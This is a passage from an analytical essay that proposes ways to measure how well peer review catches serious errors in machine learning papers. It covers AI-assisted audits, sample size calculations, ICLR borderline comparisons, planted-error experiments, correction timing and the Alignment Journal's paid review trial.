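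*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-5 to search for mistakes in 2,500 papers, comes close, but all the papers had passed review and none dated from before 2018. The average number of mistakes GPT-5 flagged per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer appendices can't fully explain the rise, because the NeurIPS figure also rose when GPT-5 read only the first ten pages.

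The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes themselves and confirmed 83%. If 83% of the reported mistakes in 2021 were also real, that share would have to have fallen to about 54% by 2025 for false alarms alone to explain the rise at NeurIPS. GPT-5 found 60% of the 90 errors the researchers planted in copies of their own papers, so it probably missed many real ones.

Hiding a paper's date from the auditors is difficult because its topic often reveals when it was written. An AI auditor's training data may also include later criticism of older papers. GPT-5 flagged a 2018 paper for overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold, an error it could only have detected using its training data. This information should make older papers look worse, so it can't explain the rise that Bianchi and colleagues found.

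For each serious error, the auditors would also have to look for a public correction, because a rise in errors per paper might mean that authors were making more mistakes, not that self-correction had weakened. They should count only corrections made within, say, three years of publication, since a paper from 2012 has had 14 years to be corrected.

Having two experts audit each of 300 papers a year from 2012 to 2025 would cost about $2.5 million. An AI system could check the papers first. The Alignment Journal puts the price of a specialised AI report at $30 to $50, and GPT-5 reported a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared. If experts audited only the papers the AI system flagged, the total would be a little over $900,000, but they would not find mistakes in papers it failed to flag.

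Even a clear decline wouldn't prove that preprints caused it, because the field grew so much in the same years. ICLR received 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 19,619 for 2026. Comparing research areas would help, because machine learning researchers adopted arXiv much faster than those in areas such as information retrieval. If errors began to go uncorrected for longer in each area soon after its researchers adopted preprints, growth alone would be a less likely explanation.

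### Reviewed papers and matched unreviewed ones

The second study would pair reviewed papers with similar unreviewed ones and have auditors look for serious errors without knowing which were which. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true error rates in the two groups, the number of papers needed in each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the groups don't differ. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power to detect a real difference of the stated size. To tell an error rate of 20% from one of 30%, the calculation is

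*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 = 290

Auditing 290 papers in each group would cost about $350,000. Telling a 20% rate of flawed papers from a 25% rate would take about 1,090 papers in each group. Missed errors would also increase the number needed. If auditors found only 60% of the flawed papers, matching the share of planted errors that GPT-5 found, true rates of 20% and 30% would look like 12% and 18%, and each group would need about 550 papers instead of 290.

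A large sample doesn't help if reviewed and unreviewed papers differ in other ways, most obviously in their authors' skill. Suppose skilled authors make a serious error in 15% of their papers and less skilled authors in 35%. If skilled authors wrote three-quarters of the reviewed papers and a quarter of the unreviewed ones, the error rates would be 20% and 30% even if reviewers had caught nothing. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed papers by the same authors would help, but authors may submit their best work for review and leave the rest on arXiv.

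Open code can bias the result in the opposite direction, because auditors can't find a bug in code they can't see. Suppose 30% of both reviewed and unreviewed papers have a serious error, and half of these errors are in the code. If 75% of the reviewed papers and 25% of the unreviewed ones share their code, auditors will find errors in about 26% of the reviewed papers and 19% of the unreviewed ones, so review will seem to do harm. The auditors could avoid this by comparing reviewed and unreviewed papers separately among those that share code and those that don't.

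Fame can bias an audit because auditors may already have heard about the errors in a famous paper. Matching papers by citations would make the comparison worse, since conference acceptance itself brings readers. A preprint that gets as many citations as a conference paper without that help is probably unusual in other ways. It would be safer to match papers on facts that predate any review, such as their topic and the authors' earlier record.

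It is also hard to find papers that no reviewer has read, since most conferences don't reveal which papers they rejected.

A randomized trial would solve most of these problems. Researchers could recruit 580 teams, each with a new preprint, pay for reviews of a random half of the papers, and then audit the latest public version of each one. If 30% of the unreviewed papers had a serious error and 20% of the reviewed ones did, review would have led authors to repair about a third of the flawed papers. At ODYSSEY's budget of about $850 a paper, the reviews would cost about $250,000 and the whole study about $600,000. Many of the teams would also submit to conferences, so the audit would have to take place before the conference reviews arrived.

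### Papers on either side of ICLR's acceptance line

ICLR publishes the reviews of papers it rejects, so researchers can compare submissions that were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected. The comparison can show whether acceptance makes authors fix the problems reviewers found, but not how skipping review affects a paper, since both groups were reviewed.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) identified 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with average scores close to the acceptance threshold. Even in this narrow band, the chance of acceptance rose from about 12% at the bottom to 86% at the top. An audit should therefore compare accepted and rejected papers with the same score. Some bias would remain, because an area chair may reject a paper after noticing an error that the scores don't reflect.

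Prestige and preprints could also distort the comparison. Among papers with the same scores, ICLR accepted those with no author from a top-25 institution slightly less often. The gap was 3.4 percentage points when an early preprint revealed the authors and 0.2 points otherwise. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that area chairs had held the less prestigious authors to a higher standard, but they judged this by outcomes such as citations and where rejected papers eventually appeared. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), which tests ways of choosing rejected ICLR papers to rescue, also relies on citations, and neither study counts errors.

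Auditors would need to read the submitted version of each paper and a later one. If accepted and rejected papers were equally flawed at submission but the accepted ones improved more, acceptance would be partly responsible for the improvement. The later version should date from soon after the decision, because rejected papers often go through review again elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues traced 70% of the rejected papers in their band to a later published record. Auditing two versions of 580 papers would cost about $700,000.

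ICLR could turn this comparison into an experiment by choosing at random among papers whose average ratings tie at the acceptance cutoff. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) simulates the 2027 conference and finds that 21% of papers tie at the cutoff and 17% score higher. To accept 32% of papers, the conference would have to accept about five in seven of the tied ones. With 40,000 papers, about 8,400 would be tied. That is far more than the study needs, so the conference could limit the lottery to authors who volunteer.

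### Errors planted with the authors' consent

Earlier experiments planted errors in only a few papers, too few to estimate a detection rate for a whole conference. A larger study would ask researchers submitting about 300 ordinary papers to help write a second version of each, with one serious error. The conference would send the correct version to its usual reviewers and the altered one to three others. Only the reviews of the correct version would count towards acceptance, so taking part wouldn't hurt a paper's chances. Those reviews would also show how often reviewers report errors that aren't there.

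If reviewers caught 30% of the errors, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The 900 extra reviews would cost $270,000 if the conference paid for them. Using volunteers instead would add 1.5% to the reviewing workload of a conference with 20,000 submissions and three reviews each. Conferences have already run larger randomized trials. In 2025 ICLR had an AI system give private feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received it revised their reviews, according to the Alignment Journal.

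The conference would probably have to warn all its reviewers that some papers contained planted errors, which might make them read more carefully than usual. Authors would also have to keep the correct version off arXiv until the reviews were in, because many reviewers search for the papers they are assigned. And authors willing to take part may write more clearly than most, which would make errors easier to spot.

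AI reviewers could read the same altered papers, which would give the direct comparison with human reviewers that earlier tests lacked. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, takes Liu and Shah's small test as a sign that language models can match human experts at finding errors, though that test made no such comparison.

In the model of uncorrected flaws, the detection rate determines how much faster correction would have to be to make up for dropping review. If reviewers catch 5% of flawed papers, correction would have to be only about 5% faster, but if they catch half, it would have to be twice as fast. The experiment couldn't show whether readers would correct flaws that much faster, because posting altered papers publicly would mislead people.

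### How long errors last

Measuring the correction rate requires a list of flawed papers that doesn't depend on earlier criticism, and the audits would supply one. For each paper, researchers would look for the first public correction, which could be a revised version, a withdrawal, a critique or a comment on a site such as PubPeer, where people discuss published papers.

Some papers will still be uncorrected when the study ends, and the analysis has to include them. Suppose there are 100 flawed papers, and critics correct 10 in their first year. Another 40 are uncorrected but only a year old when the study ends. Critics correct five of the remaining 50 in their second year. Counting 15 corrections among 100 papers gives a two-year correction rate of 15%, which is too low because 40 of the papers haven't been through their second year. Leaving those 40 out gives 15 of 60, or 25%, which is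 too high because it ignores 40 papers that went uncorrected in their first year.

Medical researchers handle the same problem by calculating the share that survives each year and multiplying the results:

share still uncorrected after two years = (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 5/50) = 0.81

So 19% of the errors are corrected within two years. Each paper counts for as long as researchers can observe it.

Studies that compare reviewed with unreviewed papers should also measure the time to correction from the day a paper first becomes public, and count the paper as unreviewed until a venue accepts it. Otherwise the comparison would exaggerate how well unreviewed work gets corrected. If critics refute a preprint within a month, its authors may withdraw it before any conference accepts it. It would then count as an unreviewed paper with a quick correction, while every paper in the reviewed group would have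 gone uncorrected at least until acceptance.

Readership and open code also affect how soon someone finds an error, so the study should compare papers with similar numbers of early readers and similar access to code. The papers should also come from the same years, since AI agents that can rerun published code may already be speeding up correction.

This study needs more papers than the matched audit does. Distinguishing a yearly correction rate of 10% from one of 15% would take about 170 corrections. To observe that many in five years, researchers would have to follow about 350 flawed papers, split evenly between the two groups. If a quarter of papers have a serious flaw, auditors would have to read about 1,400 papers to find those 350, at a cost of $840,000, not including the search for corrections.

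### The Alignment Journal as a live trial

The Alignment Journal is trying to add review to a field that has relied heavily on forum posts and preprints. Its organisers call informal feedback "extremely uneven and illegible", and say experts often examine only the most popular work closely. They are reporting an impression, not a measurement, but it matches the worry that errors last longest in papers few people read.

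The journal pays its reviewers, partly so that they read papers thoroughly and report promptly. In its early plans, the pay was roughly $500 to $2,000 a review. Under one scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The organisers thought $3,000 a paper was reasonable for research that typically costs $50,000 to $200,000.

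Each accepted paper also comes with a "reviewer abstract", which the journal now calls a review summary. In it, a reviewer explains what the paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. Authors don't have to endorse the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on its wording with the reviewer and editors. The abstract would let readers see flaws that acceptance alone doesn't reveal, but only in accepted papers.

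The organisers had tried parts of this before. Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) describes the first issue of a small publication linked to their 2024 conference. The issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers randomly assigned authors to review one another's work, so people often reviewed papers outside their expertise.

For ODYSSEY, the next conference in the series, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Authors and reviewers rarely clashed over the abstracts. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. When the organisers described the trial, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments.

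One of the three ODYSSEY abstracts that the organisers published as examples shows how the format can help. Abram Demski's paper on decision theory criticised earlier proofs for relying on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, praised the paper's new framework but warned readers that its theorems rely on strong assumptions too. But the organisers chose this example to show the format's value, and the trial didn't measure how many errors reviewers found.

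The journal opened to all authors in October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. Its website has since listed four manuscripts under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. Researchers can nominate themselves for the other six.

The journal is unusually well suited to studying what review does because it requires submissions, with few exceptions, to be public preprints already. Auditors could compare each paper before and after review, which would take a much smaller sample than comparing separate groups of reviewed and unreviewed papers. If review removed a serious error from a tenth of papers and added none, about 80 papers would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

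Authors also find errors without a reviewer's help, so the journal would need a comparison group. It could ask a random half of its authors to wait three months for review, then audit the public versions of all the papers at the end of that time. The delay would conflict with the journal's aim of fast review.

To measure how well reviewers detect errors, the journal would have to record every serious error each reviewer reported before seeing the other reviews, and whether the authors fixed it. It would need the same records for rejected papers. It would also have to record any errors readers found later, in its own papers and in similar preprints it never reviewed. The organisers have promised to publish combined data on the review process, but the outcomes they named in their early plans were speed, agreement between editors about review quality and authors' satisfaction, none of which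 measures how many errors reviewers catch.

The journal's small size is another obstacle. When discussing AI tools, the organisers acknowledged that it has too few users to provide statistical power. The ILIAD proceedings handled about 25 submissions a round. At that rate, the journal would need more than three rounds to collect 80 papers and about 12 to collect 290.

Its results would also apply to only part of AI research. The journal welcomes refutations of published results, which could help critics get credit for finding errors. But it normally turns away papers that introduce benchmarks and tests of AI models that don't advance theory, so the study would provide little evidence about companies' claims or leaderboard rankings.
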